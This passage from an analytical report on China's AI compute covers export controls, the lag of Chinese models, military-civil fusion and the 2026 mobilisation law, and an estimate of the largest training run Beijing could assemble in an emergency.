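| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | None | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | H800s | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

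The three Chinese models used similar amounts of compute, each at most about an eighth of what Meta had used a year earlier. Over that period, Chinese labs improved their models without much larger initial training runs. The table excludes later training by trial and error, which has become a larger share of total training compute.

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first export controls. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. The total chip-hours used to train its V3 model imply that the run took 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour and excluding earlier research and failed experiments.

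DeepSeek now plans to use Huawei chips on a much larger scale, installing 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. Each is about half as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision, so together they equal about 80,000 H100e. That is almost 40 times the computing power of the cluster that trained V3, but under 5 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Huawei designed the 950DT largely to generate answers quickly, so much of the new fleet will probably serve users. After the failure with R2, it is still uncertain whether these chips can also train a leading model.

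Huawei's own facilities are also small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

Like DeepSeek before it, Moonshot trained a very large mixture-of-experts model on old H800s and released it openly. Its newer model, Kimi K3, has improved the reputation of Chinese open models, according to Jin and colleagues. Open release also lets other companies run a model on their own chips, which helps a lab that has too few chips to serve everyone.

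Alibaba has more money and its own chip designer. Chan reports that the company's capital spending rose 60 percent from a year earlier to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, while revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53 percent to nearly 61 billion yuan. In September it introduced the Zhenwu V900, which its chief executive called the most powerful AI chip in China, and in November it released its leading model, Qwen4-Max. If Alibaba succeeds in training its next leading model on its own chips, that will be stronger evidence than chip sales that Chinese chips can replace foreign ones.

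### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines many test results into one score for each model. When a Chinese model sets a new high for Chinese models, Epoch AI measures its lag as the time since a US model first reached that score. The lag has averaged seven months since 2023, with individual lags ranging from about four to 14 months.

Independent testing has sometimes found larger differences on practical work. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's V3.1 in September 2025, the best US model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. A smaller US model performed about as well as V3.1 overall and cost 35 percent less to use. The center belongs to a government competing with China, but its result fits a common pattern in which the gap tends to be wider on long tasks than on exam questions.

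Chinese labs are further behind OpenAI in compute than the seven-month lag in their models suggests. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, or grew by a factor of about 2.2 every seven months. On that basis, OpenAI had nearly 800,000 H100e seven months before the end of the year, about ten times DeepSeek's planned Huawei fleet. Chinese models are better than their makers' hardware would suggest, partly because followers can learn from published research and from the leaders' finished models.

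Test scores are also a poor measure of a lab's ability to serve users. If a model writes 50,000 tokens on each of a test's 1,000 questions, the whole test takes 50 million tokens. China's AI services processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, nearly three million times as many. A lab with very few chips can therefore get an excellent score. In February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model was among the best in the world, the company stopped accepting new payments from developers for almost three weeks because it lacked server capacity.

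A shortage of compute for experiments takes longer to show. Labs try many ideas at small scale before they commit to a large run, and a lab that can try only a tenth as many will miss some good ones. About half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training in 2025, according to Epoch AI, which had earlier found that experiments used most of OpenAI's research and training compute, with final training runs using less. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet could supply the chip-hours used in DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about an hour and a half.

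Chinese researchers have described a shortage of compute. Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a vast amount of compute to research on its next models. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower general knowledge to its smaller amount of training compute.

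Revenue is a rough sign of the same gap. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and customers' reluctance to pay for software explain some of the difference, so chips can't explain all of it. Lower revenue also leaves the labs with less money to rent or buy chips.

### Did controls slow China or speed up substitution?

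The strongest evidence that controls slowed China is the amount of compute it did not get. Nvidia said that China and other restricted destinations brought in 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue before the October 2023 rule. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100e in 2026. A fifth of that would be 4.6 million, over four times what Chinese chipmakers will produce. Smuggled and rented chips make up some of the difference. Without the controls, Chinese companies might have bought less than a fifth, either because they couldn't afford it or because Beijing would have limited imports, as it did with the H200. But even half of the 4.6 million would be twice China's own output.

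There is also good evidence that the bans changed Chinese companies' behaviour. They buy more Huawei chips than they would if Nvidia's were freely available, and Lau of Tencent expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run. Jin and colleagues find a similar shift in software. Around major US policy events, developers in China made 0.143 more copies of each open language-model project per week, compared with an increase of 0.012 in the United States. After 2022, Chinese research also moved towards methods that need less compute.

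That study reports only an association. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first controls, and its success would have drawn Chinese developers to language models even without them. The comparison with US developers only partly removes this problem, because Americans could use ChatGPT directly and Chinese developers mostly could not. China's five-year plans had also made technological self-reliance a priority well before 2022.

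Export controls can both slow Chinese labs and speed up the substitution of domestic hardware, but so far the slowdown looks larger. Chinese companies have replaced only part of the hardware they lost, and efficient training has hidden some of the damage in test results. The case for faster substitution depends mostly on what happens after 2028, when Chinese memory makers may be able to supply far more AI chips. If they succeed, the controls will have deprived Chinese labs of several years of cheap compute and Nvidia of a market it might not win back.

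## What does military-civil fusion let the state call on?

In a war or a grave crisis, China's government could legally take over almost any data centre in the country, though there is very little public evidence that anyone has practised commandeering chips. In ordinary times, the armed forces buy AI from civilian suppliers or develop it with them. The emergency power matters because the clusters that Alibaba and ByteDance keep for their own models appear to sit outside the national computing network, so officials would need another way to get those chips in a crisis.

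### An old policy under a newer name

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, firms and infrastructure between civilian and military use. It grew out of attempts to reform the defence industry. In the 1980s Deng Xiaoping's government cut military spending and told arms factories to make civilian goods. By the 1990s the civilian economy was advancing faster than the arms factories, and leaders wanted the military to use its technology. Hu Jintao's government adopted the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in January 2017 the Communist Party set up a central commission, headed by Xi, to run it.

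Washington then began to cite the policy as a reason for restrictions, including limits on visas for some Chinese students in 2020, and Chinese officials now use the term much less in public. They more often write of "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities", which is a change more of wording than of aim. The new phrase is the title of a chapter in the draft Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 (NPC Observer, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026—2030年）规划纲要*, 2026). In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Samantha Hoffman, who studies Chinese mobilisation, describes it as a single agenda for economic development and defence.

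The military can get AI from civilians by buying it, doing joint research with them, or compelling them to provide it. Buying and joint research need a willing partner, while compulsion normally requires a formal decision to mobilise.

### What does the military buy?

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) provides the best public evidence on purchases. It draws on 2,857 AI-related defence contract award notices published between January 2023 and December 2024. CSET, which published the study, says that long-established defence companies lead this market, but that newer vendors and research institutions also seem to play an important part.

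The notices cover two years and list 1,560 winning organisations, of which 338 won more than once, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. If each notice had a single winner, the other 1,222 organisations won one contract each, and the repeat winners averaged almost five each, for a total of 1,635 contracts, or 57 percent of all those awarded.

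The number of contracts is a rough guide to how much the military depends on a supplier, because a small software licence counts the same as a large command system. Public notices also leave out secret contracts, which probably go more often to the old defence groups, so the sample may overstate the role of newcomers. The figures are weak evidence about military access to compute, because a contract for an AI system does not show whose chips run it.

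A later CSET study examined thousands of purchase requests instead. They cover drone swarms, deepfake tools and autonomous decision-making systems, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Requests are good evidence of what officers want, though some will never lead to a working system.

Commercial language models have spread quickly through the armed forces. Private companies have won more military contracts for tools based on DeepSeek's models than state-owned ones have, according to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Military researchers often discuss possible uses for these models, and some pilot projects have started. Private firms may do better with these tools than in military AI generally because adapting a finished model takes much less money and equipment than building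 a weapons system.

Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a small software company can install one on the military's own servers without DeepSeek being involved in the sale or even knowing about it. Open release has given the armed forces a strong model without any compulsion, but no extra chips.

The US military also buys commercial AI. In July 2025, the Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to a congressional report cited by Asia Times.

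### Joint research

At universities, it is hard to separate military purchasing from joint research. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024, according to an article carried by Magzter. These contracts paid for research as much as for products. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network linking the sensors that find a target to the weapons that attack it. Others involved tracking fast-moving targets, designing underwater drones and making drone swarms more sensitive to changes in radio frequencies.

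Companies cooperate too. The carmaker BYD shares equipment with state arms groups and won a state award for battery innovations it developed with a defence research institute, according to a report described by Asia Times.

The closest public example involving pooled compute is the training run that Shanghai AI Laboratory and the military's National University of Defense Technology carried out across nine clusters. It was a research partnership, apparently without an emergency order. The run shows that military researchers are learning to use scattered clusters, but leaves open whether they can get chips from an unwilling owner.

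### Who can requisition what?

The state's main compulsory power is in the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, which covered the requisition of civilian resources and related compensation (Library of Congress, 2010). A revised version, which took effect on 1 October 2026, defines mobilisation as measures that "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities" (translated in China Daily, *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities*, 2026).

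The rules on who can order mobilisation come from the final law, as printed in 人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). The details of requisition come from the draft released in April 2026. In November, Yangtze Evening Post reported a talk on the final law by a district mobilisation office in Nanjing. The talk matches the draft on what governments can take, what is exempt and how owners get their property back.

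| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who decides to mobilise? | The Standing Committee of the national legislature, on a proposal from the State Council and the Central Military Commission. The president then issues the order |
| What if there is no time? | Under a direct threat that needs an immediate response, the State Council and the commission can act first, and must report to the Standing Committee at the same time |
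| Who carries out a requisition? | A government at county level or above, after a military unit has submitted a request |
| What can it take? | Facilities, equipment, premises and other goods that organisations or individuals own or use |
| What is exempt? | Household necessities and homes, and what care institutions need for the people they look after |
| When? | After a decision to mobilise, if reserves can't meet the need in time |
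| What does the owner get? | A receipt, the return of the property, and fair compensation for damage and direct economic losses |
| What if a company refuses? | An order to comply, then enforcement and possibly a fine |

The legislature is unlikely to hold up a decision that the leadership wants. The Polish institute OSW, in *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), argues that the revision of the defence mobilisation law strengthens the Party's and Xi's direct control and in effect removes state bodies from the decision. It considers the new law a significant, though not revolutionary, extension of the state's ability to mobilise resources quickly, including digital ones.

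The conditions for using the law are also broad. The older list covered threats to China's sovereignty, unity, territory and security, and the revision added threats to its "development interests". The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank cited in Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*, thinks this could let Beijing invoke the law without a war. Officials could perhaps argue that a severe trade embargo qualifies.

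The April draft also leaves room for requisition during military exercises, under separate rules set by the State Council and the Central Military Commission. A military unit might therefore be able to borrow civilian equipment for training without a national mobilisation.

The final law adds expropriation, which was not in the draft. According to 愛傳媒's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修* (2026), requisition gives the state temporary use of property, while expropriation transfers ownership to the state. The difference may be smaller than it sounds for AI chips, because a chip returned after three years has lost much of its value.

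Compensation could be a bigger problem for the owner. China's basic defence law also promises fair compensation for direct economic losses, according to China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020). Suppose a government took 10,000 H100s for 90 days. At SemiAnalysis's price of $2.35 an hour, the lost rent would be:

10,000 × 24 × 90 × $2.35 ≈ $51 million

A company might recover that sum if officials accepted lost rent as a direct loss. It would find it much harder to claim for customers who had moved to a rival, or for a new model that came out three months late.

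### Does the law cover data centres?

The April draft doesn't mention data centres or compute. The final law's chapters on planning, reserves and military production mention data and software, but not compute. This omission gives data centre owners little protection, because the draft's definition of civilian resources covers facilities and equipment. The exemptions protect homes and orphanages, but not data centres.

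Officials could also reach compute by other routes:

- **Priority supply.** After mobilisation, anyone who provides equipment, technology, data or software for military production must serve that work first. A cloud company could have to put an arms maker's jobs ahead of its other customers without losing its machines.
- **Sector duties.** Telecom and cybersecurity organisations must support defence tasks and train teams for them in peacetime. This covers the three big state telecom companies.
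- **Control of networks.** Under the April draft, the State Council and the Central Military Commission could take control of telecom and information networks in mobilised areas.
- **Building requirements.** The NDRC and military departments draw up a catalogue of projects that must meet defence requirements from the design stage. The NDRC also plans the national computing network, so it could propose data centres for the catalogue. The law itself doesn't list what is in it.

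Chinese experts are starting to mention compute explicitly. Li Weihai, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told China National Defence News, a military newspaper, in October 2026 that the revised law extends mobilisation to data support, "compute scheduling" and network protection. In the same interview, Xu Kui of the National Defence University counted AI among the "emerging fields" in which the law calls for mobilisation forces. Li's remark is the clearest public sign that military planners may see the scheduling of data centres as a mobilisation task, but it is a scholar's interpretation, and the article of the law he was explaining doesn't mention compute scheduling.

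Other military writing gives compute less attention. In the same newspaper in June 2026, Li Jinliang proposed a live database of resources for mobilisation. His examples were people, equipment, production capacity, transport and medical care. He wanted AI to match those resources to military needs, so in his proposal AI is a tool for mobilising other resources.

Local offices are at least discussing digital mobilisation. In December 2025 the head of Shanghai's data bureau lectured at a forum held by the city's mobilisation office, according to Shanghai's civil defence newsletter. His bureau already collects reports from compute suppliers, so it would know where to find chips, but his lecture was about data flows and the city's economy. There appears to be no published account of an exercise in which a local government requisitioned AI chips or handed a data centre to the armed forces.

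### Is every company's compute already at the military's disposal?

Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) describes any Chinese company in the listed sectors as "by law, a defence asset once mobilisation is declared". Datenna sells screening of Chinese firms, so it benefits when clients worry about this risk. Hoffman argues more carefully that the law treats a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as something the state can mobilise, and that AI companies have continuing duties to prepare in peacetime. She also cites a March 2026 article in the military's main newspaper, which argued that civilian technology and infrastructure can be integrated directly into the combat system.

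The legal argument is strong. Thorne, an analyst at the security firm Recorded Future, told a US congressional commission in *China's National Defense Mobilization System* (2024) that the authorities could requisition both public and private resources in a crisis. China's courts are not meaningfully independent of the Party, as Domino Theory notes, so a company would have little hope of stopping an order it thought unlawful. State-owned data centres are easier still to call on, since officials can instruct them as their owner.

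The law's article on data requires the state to set up a data system for mobilisation, to collect and use closely related data "according to law", and to keep the data secure. It sets a direction for later regulations but does not specify exactly what a company must hand over. Datenna goes too far in interpreting it as authority to collect any relevant data from any Chinese entity. Similarly, the duty to prepare for mobilisation does not give the military the right to run jobs on Alibaba's servers in ordinary times.

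The claim also fails for the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which make up over a third of their compute by ChinaTalk's count. Beijing could order ByteDance to hand over its accounts, but it couldn't requisition Oracle's machines in Malaysia, and Oracle could cut off access.

Even inside China, the state can't always use what it has the right to take. China has about 70 percent of the world's drone-making capacity, yet researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that its drone industry could meet only 60 percent of the country's wartime needs. An article from a Beijing defence think tank, cited by Domino Theory, attributed most of the shortfall to the difficulty of mobilising civilian firms. It argued that resources are only "potential" if the state can't quickly identify, organise and legally allocate them.

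The state may find it easier to identify compute than drone parts. In *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, Richter and Rosen describe information systems that China is building to track what it could mobilise, and the revised law requires government departments to pass on the relevant statistics. Pengcheng Laboratory's platform already monitors most of the country's AI compute. Organising the machines would be harder than identifying them, because the civilian scheduling system is unfinished and military software written for one chip may not run on another.

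Requisitioning private clusters would also disrupt the services that run on them, such as ByteDance's Doubao model, which a great many people and businesses use. Hoffman quotes another Chinese article that questions whether the state could keep mobilising resources through a long, high-technology war without setting off wider economic and social risks. These risks are a good reason to expect officials to start with state-owned machines and leave the busiest private ones until later.

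In peacetime, several obstacles limit cooperation with the military. A company that wants classified work needs a secrecy clearance, which can be difficult to get if it has foreign shareholders. Many contracts never appear in public, so a newcomer may not know what the military needs. The old defence groups already have the clearances and personal contacts, which helps explain why they still lead in CSET's data. But the 1,560 winners of public contracts show these barriers don't keep everyone out, and the DeepSeek contracts suggest they matter less for ordinary software.

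Fear of sanctions is another obstacle, especially for companies that buy American technology or sell abroad. The Pentagon added Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, which Tencent called a mistake. Companies that avoid military work may still face sanctions. According to Hoffman, the US Treasury secretary threatened sanctions in July 2026 after a White House adviser accused Moonshot of stealing capabilities from Anthropic. The threat of sanctions is probably becoming a weaker deterrent, because a company that can no longer buy Nvidia's chips or rent them abroad has less to lose by working with the military.

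## How large a training run could Beijing assemble in an emergency?

An emergency order could probably give one Chinese team enough chips for a training run of 2 to 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, about eight to 22 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K3, one of China's largest models. At best, that would match the largest US run with a public estimate, which dates from 2025. The Chinese run would finish seven to 14 months after the order. There is little sign that Beijing wants to issue such an order.

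### Does Beijing want a single national project?

Most of the evidence suggests that Beijing cares more about getting AI into wide use than about building the most capable models. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 promotes AI across the economy, science and government. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) contrasts China's emphasis on cheap, "good enough" open models with an American bet on the most capable ones. Compute vouchers fit this pattern because they spread small sums over many firms. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the approach "managed pluralism", which sounds more like competing companies under state guidance than one national laboratory.

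Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the opposing case, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a top priority in increasingly centralised Party planning. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The paper cites as evidence the same AI Plus plan and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with money from the city and the science ministry. CSET describes another state-backed route to AGI in Wuhan, where researchers are testing AI agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings, with a national rollout planned.

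Official references to AGI are weak evidence of a national project. High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese technology, finds that Beijing's policy documents use the Chinese term for AGI almost interchangeably with the one for ordinary AI, and promise the same support for compute, data and applications. The heads of private labs talk about AGI far more openly.

In December 2025, China launched a central project, an AI system that carries out scientific research on the national supercomputing network, according to The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026). The launch came a month after President Trump announced the Genesis Mission, a US programme for AI in science. Neither this system nor the Wuhan project appears to concentrate the country's chips on one model. Even DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 Huawei chips is for serving users, and the company has no current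 plans to train models on it, TechNode (2026) reports.

A crisis or a US breakthrough could change the leadership's mind much faster than China could add chips, so the size of a possible run matters even if nobody is planning one.

### Which chips could the project use?

The calculation starts with the roughly 1.8 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025 and subtracts chips for four reasons. The percentages subtracted are assumptions, since no public inventory records all the relevant properties of these chips.

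| Share of chips kept at each step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern, installed and working | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| At a site large enough to be useful | 40% | 60% | 75% |
| From one compatible family | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Can be taken from existing work | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| **Share of the total left** | **2.5%** | **10%** | **25%** |
| **H100e left** | **45,000** | **180,000** | **450,000** |

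Compatibility is the easiest assumption to check. Huawei chips make up about 39 percent of the total, close to the share assumed in the central case. Foreign chips make up about half, the share assumed in the high case, but they span several generations and include the slow H20.

The four shares also depend on one another. Large sites tend to have newer and more uniform chips, so multiplying the shares may remove too many chips. But those chips are probably also the busiest, which has the opposite effect.

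No known data centre could supply 180,000 H100e alone, but several together plausibly could. Epoch AI puts Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in Hebei, at about 130,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) gives about 123,000 for a campus in Inner Mongolia that ByteDance may use. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives about 81,000 for Huawei's Horinger campus, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

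Together these three sites have about 334,000 H100e and lie within roughly 300 km of one another. Beijing could therefore reach the central case by taking over most of the capacity at two of them and linking the two sites, although Zhangbei's chips may not match the Huawei 910Cs at the other two. If the project used only 910Cs, it would need about 237,000, just over a quarter of the 907,000 that Cottier and Bye estimate Huawei had sold by March 2026.

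### How big would the run be?

If the chips do useful work at 35 percent of their peak 16-bit speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

180,000 × 989 trillion × 0.35 × 8.64 million ≈ 5.4 × 10²⁶ calculations

The low case assumes 15 percent efficiency, about what the nine-cluster run achieved. The high case assumes 40 percent, close to Meta's result with Llama 3. All three cases assume a 100-day run.

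| Run | Calculations | Relative to Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat 2.0 (Meituan) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.4 times |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Emergency run, low case | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 times |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 21 times |
| Emergency run, central case | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 22 times |
| Emergency run, high case | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 64 times |
| Colossus 2 for 100 days at 35 percent | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | About 140 times |

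The two Chinese estimates come from *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). The Kimi K3 estimate is a rough guess. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used, so Cunningham borrows the figure of 35 trillion tokens from LongCat. The Grok 4 estimate comes from Epoch AI, which calls it the largest known training run.

The central-case estimate is probably too high for Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that a well-tuned Ascend run reaches about 30 percent of peak speed while it is making progress, and assumes that it makes progress only 40 to 75 percent of the time. The overall efficiency would then be 12 to 22.5 percent, enough for a run of 1.8 to 3.5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Training at 8-bit precision could in principle double the speed, but the 910C doesn't directly support the 8-bit format that DeepSeek uses for training.

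China has added chips since the end of 2025. If the same shares applied, starting from the ministry's September 2026 total instead would raise every case by about 45 percent.

The American comparison is harder to keep current because labs rarely publish their training compute any more. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace had continued after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run by December 2026 would be around 5 × 10²⁷ calculations. Growth may have slowed, but the central case for China would probably still be well behind.

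A single US site could finish the central run much faster. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee had 1.1 million H100e by June 2026. At the same efficiency, it could do so in about 16 days.

### How long would it take?

The times below are rough judgements, except that the time for moving chips draws on documented installations.

| Step | Likely time | Would an order shorten it? |
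|---|---|---|
| Find suitable chips | One to three weeks | Yes, by forcing owners to report |
| Take control and clear existing jobs | Two to six weeks | Yes, more than any other step |
| Link sites or move chips | One to four months | Partly, by giving the work priority |
| Adapt and test the software, at the same time | Two to six months | Very little |
| Stabilise the whole cluster | One to three months | Very little |
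| Train the model | 100 days | Only by adding chips |

The team can adapt the software while others connect the sites, so the total time is about seven months if everything goes well and 14 if it doesn't.

Finding the chips should be fairly quick because the state's monitoring platform already covers most of the country's AI compute. The government's requisition powers would help most in taking control of them, since a private company would have to negotiate with Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, each of which has good reasons to refuse.

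Linking existing sites is probably easier than moving their chips. Raising the Ulanqab campus from 123,000 to 180,000 H100e would require moving in about 75,000 910Cs, which need roughly 100 megawatts, nearly half as much as the campus already provides for its servers. It would also require dismantling working machines at other sites.

Moving chips can still be fast if a building is ready. xAI filled a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 graphics processors in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to bring delivered hardware into service in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year.

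A new site would take too long for most emergencies. At Ulanqab, about 15 months passed between land clearing and the first working building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the average there at about two years from starting a building's shell to running it at nearly full capacity. Colossus 2, the fastest large US project, went from land clearing to 278,000 H100e in under eight months, and to 1.1 million in under 16.

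Software is the least predictable step, as DeepSeek's failure with R2 shows, but Chinese engineers have since gained experience. Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 domestic chips without rolling back to an earlier version of the model. Cunningham finds the account technically plausible, though nobody outside the company can verify it. An emergency project would do best to start with a team that has already trained models on the chosen chips.

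The project would still have to make a cluster several times that size work reliably, and engineers often discover faults only by running the whole system. Officials can't do much to speed up this work, even if they set a deadline.

A government order would also do little to bring in new chips. DeepSeek has asked officials to encourage Huawei to deliver its chips sooner, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*. The state could move one customer to the front of the queue, but memory shortages limit the total supply. Outlook Business reports that DeepSeek's order could take more than a year to fill.

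The timetable could shorten as Chinese sites grow. Epoch AI expects Ulanqab to reach 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027, more than twice the central case. If it does, and the buildings share a fast enough network, Beijing could run the training there without linking separate sites or moving chips.

### What does the calculation leave out?

The calculation mainly omits the experiments that come before the final run. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of a programme's compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds the same pattern at two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. On Cunningham's estimate, a final run of 5.4 × 10²⁶ calculations would imply a total of at least 2.7 × 10²⁷, enough to occupy the same 180,000 H100e for 500 days.

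Beijing could save some of that time by running experiments on chips that are too old or too different for the main run, and by reusing a design that already works. But it would be using that design at more than 20 times the scale of Kimi K3. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas describes experiments as essential before such a large bet. A team that skipped them could spend 100 days training a disappointing model.

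Data could be a problem too. Developers normally increase a model's size and its training text together. By the usual rule, one way to use 5.4 × 10²⁶ calculations would be:

6 × 520 billion active parameters × 175 trillion tokens ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁶

That is about five times as much text as Meituan reported for LongCat. The government could open official archives or order companies to share their data, but much of it would be repetitive or of little use for training. The team might have to generate a lot of text with existing models.

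The project would also need engineers who know how to run very large clusters, and most of them work for competing companies. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* lists the time spent adapting models to Chinese chips as one of the main burdens of the compute shortage. The government could assign these engineers to one team, but it would be harder to make rivals share what they know or work well together.

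After the main run, the model would need reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from the scores. Modern reinforcement learning consists mostly of generating answers, so separate copies of the model can do much of it at different sites. This work suits Huawei's chips and a scattered network better than the main run does. Serving the finished model would require additional chips, though far fewer if only government users had access.

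### What would China give up?

The central case, an order for 180,000 H100e, would take about 10 percent of the H100e in the country. ChinaTalk's demand estimate implies that all Chinese AI training needed about 128,000 H100e, so the order would exceed that by about 40 percent. If officials took the chips from training clusters, most other large training work in China would stop.

Taking chips from inference would interrupt services instead. ByteDance's Doubao handled most of the country's tokens in March 2026, so losing a site like Ulanqab could affect a huge number of users. China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026) cites a report by IDC and the server maker Inspur that attributes the surge in token use to AI agents. So an interruption would increasingly stop work that businesses have handed to AI, as well as casual conversations.

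Companies would have few places to move those services, because a crisis serious enough to justify the order would probably also cut off many of the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

The financial cost would be fairly small. Renting 180,000 H100e for 100 days would cost about $1 billion at SemiAnalysis's March price for H100s, or around $400 million at the July rent for Huawei's 910B. The lost research could hurt China far more. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba try different ideas and publish many of their methods, so one lab's success helps the others. If the emergency project took their chips for a year and then failed, China would have no new model and would have lost a year of that research.

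## Does central direction build AI capacity faster than markets do?

So far, central direction has not built AI capacity faster than markets. US private companies have added compute faster than anyone in China, and private firms now drive most of the growth in China too. The Chinese state is good at supplying power and land, which helps every builder in the country, but it is much worse at putting the machines to useful work.

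An emergency order mostly moves chips from one user to another. Over several years, the better system is the one that keeps adding chips and using them. "Faster" can mean three things: how quickly installed compute grows, how long it takes to get from a decision to a working data centre, and how much of the compute does valuable AI work. A province that finished a data hall in seven months but found no customers would have built quickly without getting any valuable AI work from the compute.

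The comparison below covers Chinese state-led building (by telecom companies, local governments and state labs), Chinese private building and US private building. The two Chinese groups overlap. For example, VNET, a private operator, announced its campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, at a ceremony with the city government and Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings, which has a state-owned parent.

### Which group adds compute fastest?

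The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The five largest US owners raised their share, so their stock grew faster than the total, while China's share fell. Epoch AI puts the five largest AI data centres, all private and American, at about 4.9 million H100e in total, nearly twice China's official national total for September 2026.

There appear to be no published figures that divide China's AI compute into state and private shares, but ownership of data centres gives a rough idea. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 facilities and finds that the state telecom companies had most of the market in the 2010s but own only a third of capacity today. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth, nearly all of it rented. The telecom companies' share of AI compute is smaller, at around an eighth, and local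 governments and state labs own some of the rest.

State-backed projects can grow quickly. The supercomputing node in Zhengzhou began trials in February 2026 with 30,000 Chinese AI chips. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, says the city had a cluster of 100,000 by late August, apparently an expansion of the same node. If those chips match the average Chinese chip in ChinaTalk's count, the cluster is equivalent to about 37,000 H100s, a fortieth of the capacity of the largest US site.

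Whether Chinese or US cloud companies are increasing capital spending faster depends on the period measured. The investment bank Jefferies, quoted by the Chinese financial site JRJ, found that capital spending by Chinese cloud companies rose 30 percent over four quarters, compared with 76 percent for US ones. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, Chinese spending rose 105 percent and US spending 88 percent. One quarter is weak evidence, because chips arrive in large batches, but it suggests that Chinese firms have stopped falling behind in percentage terms.

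The International Energy Agency expects Chinese data-centre capacity to grow by about 19 percent a year to 2030, from 28 to 67 gigawatts, and US capacity by 14 percent a year, from 52 to 100 gigawatts, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. Although China's capacity would grow faster, its gap with the United States would widen from 24 to 33 gigawatts.

### How long does a data centre take?

| Site | Builder | Power | Construction time | Megawatts per month |
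|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hohhot expansion | China Mobile (state) | Not given | 211 days | Unknown |
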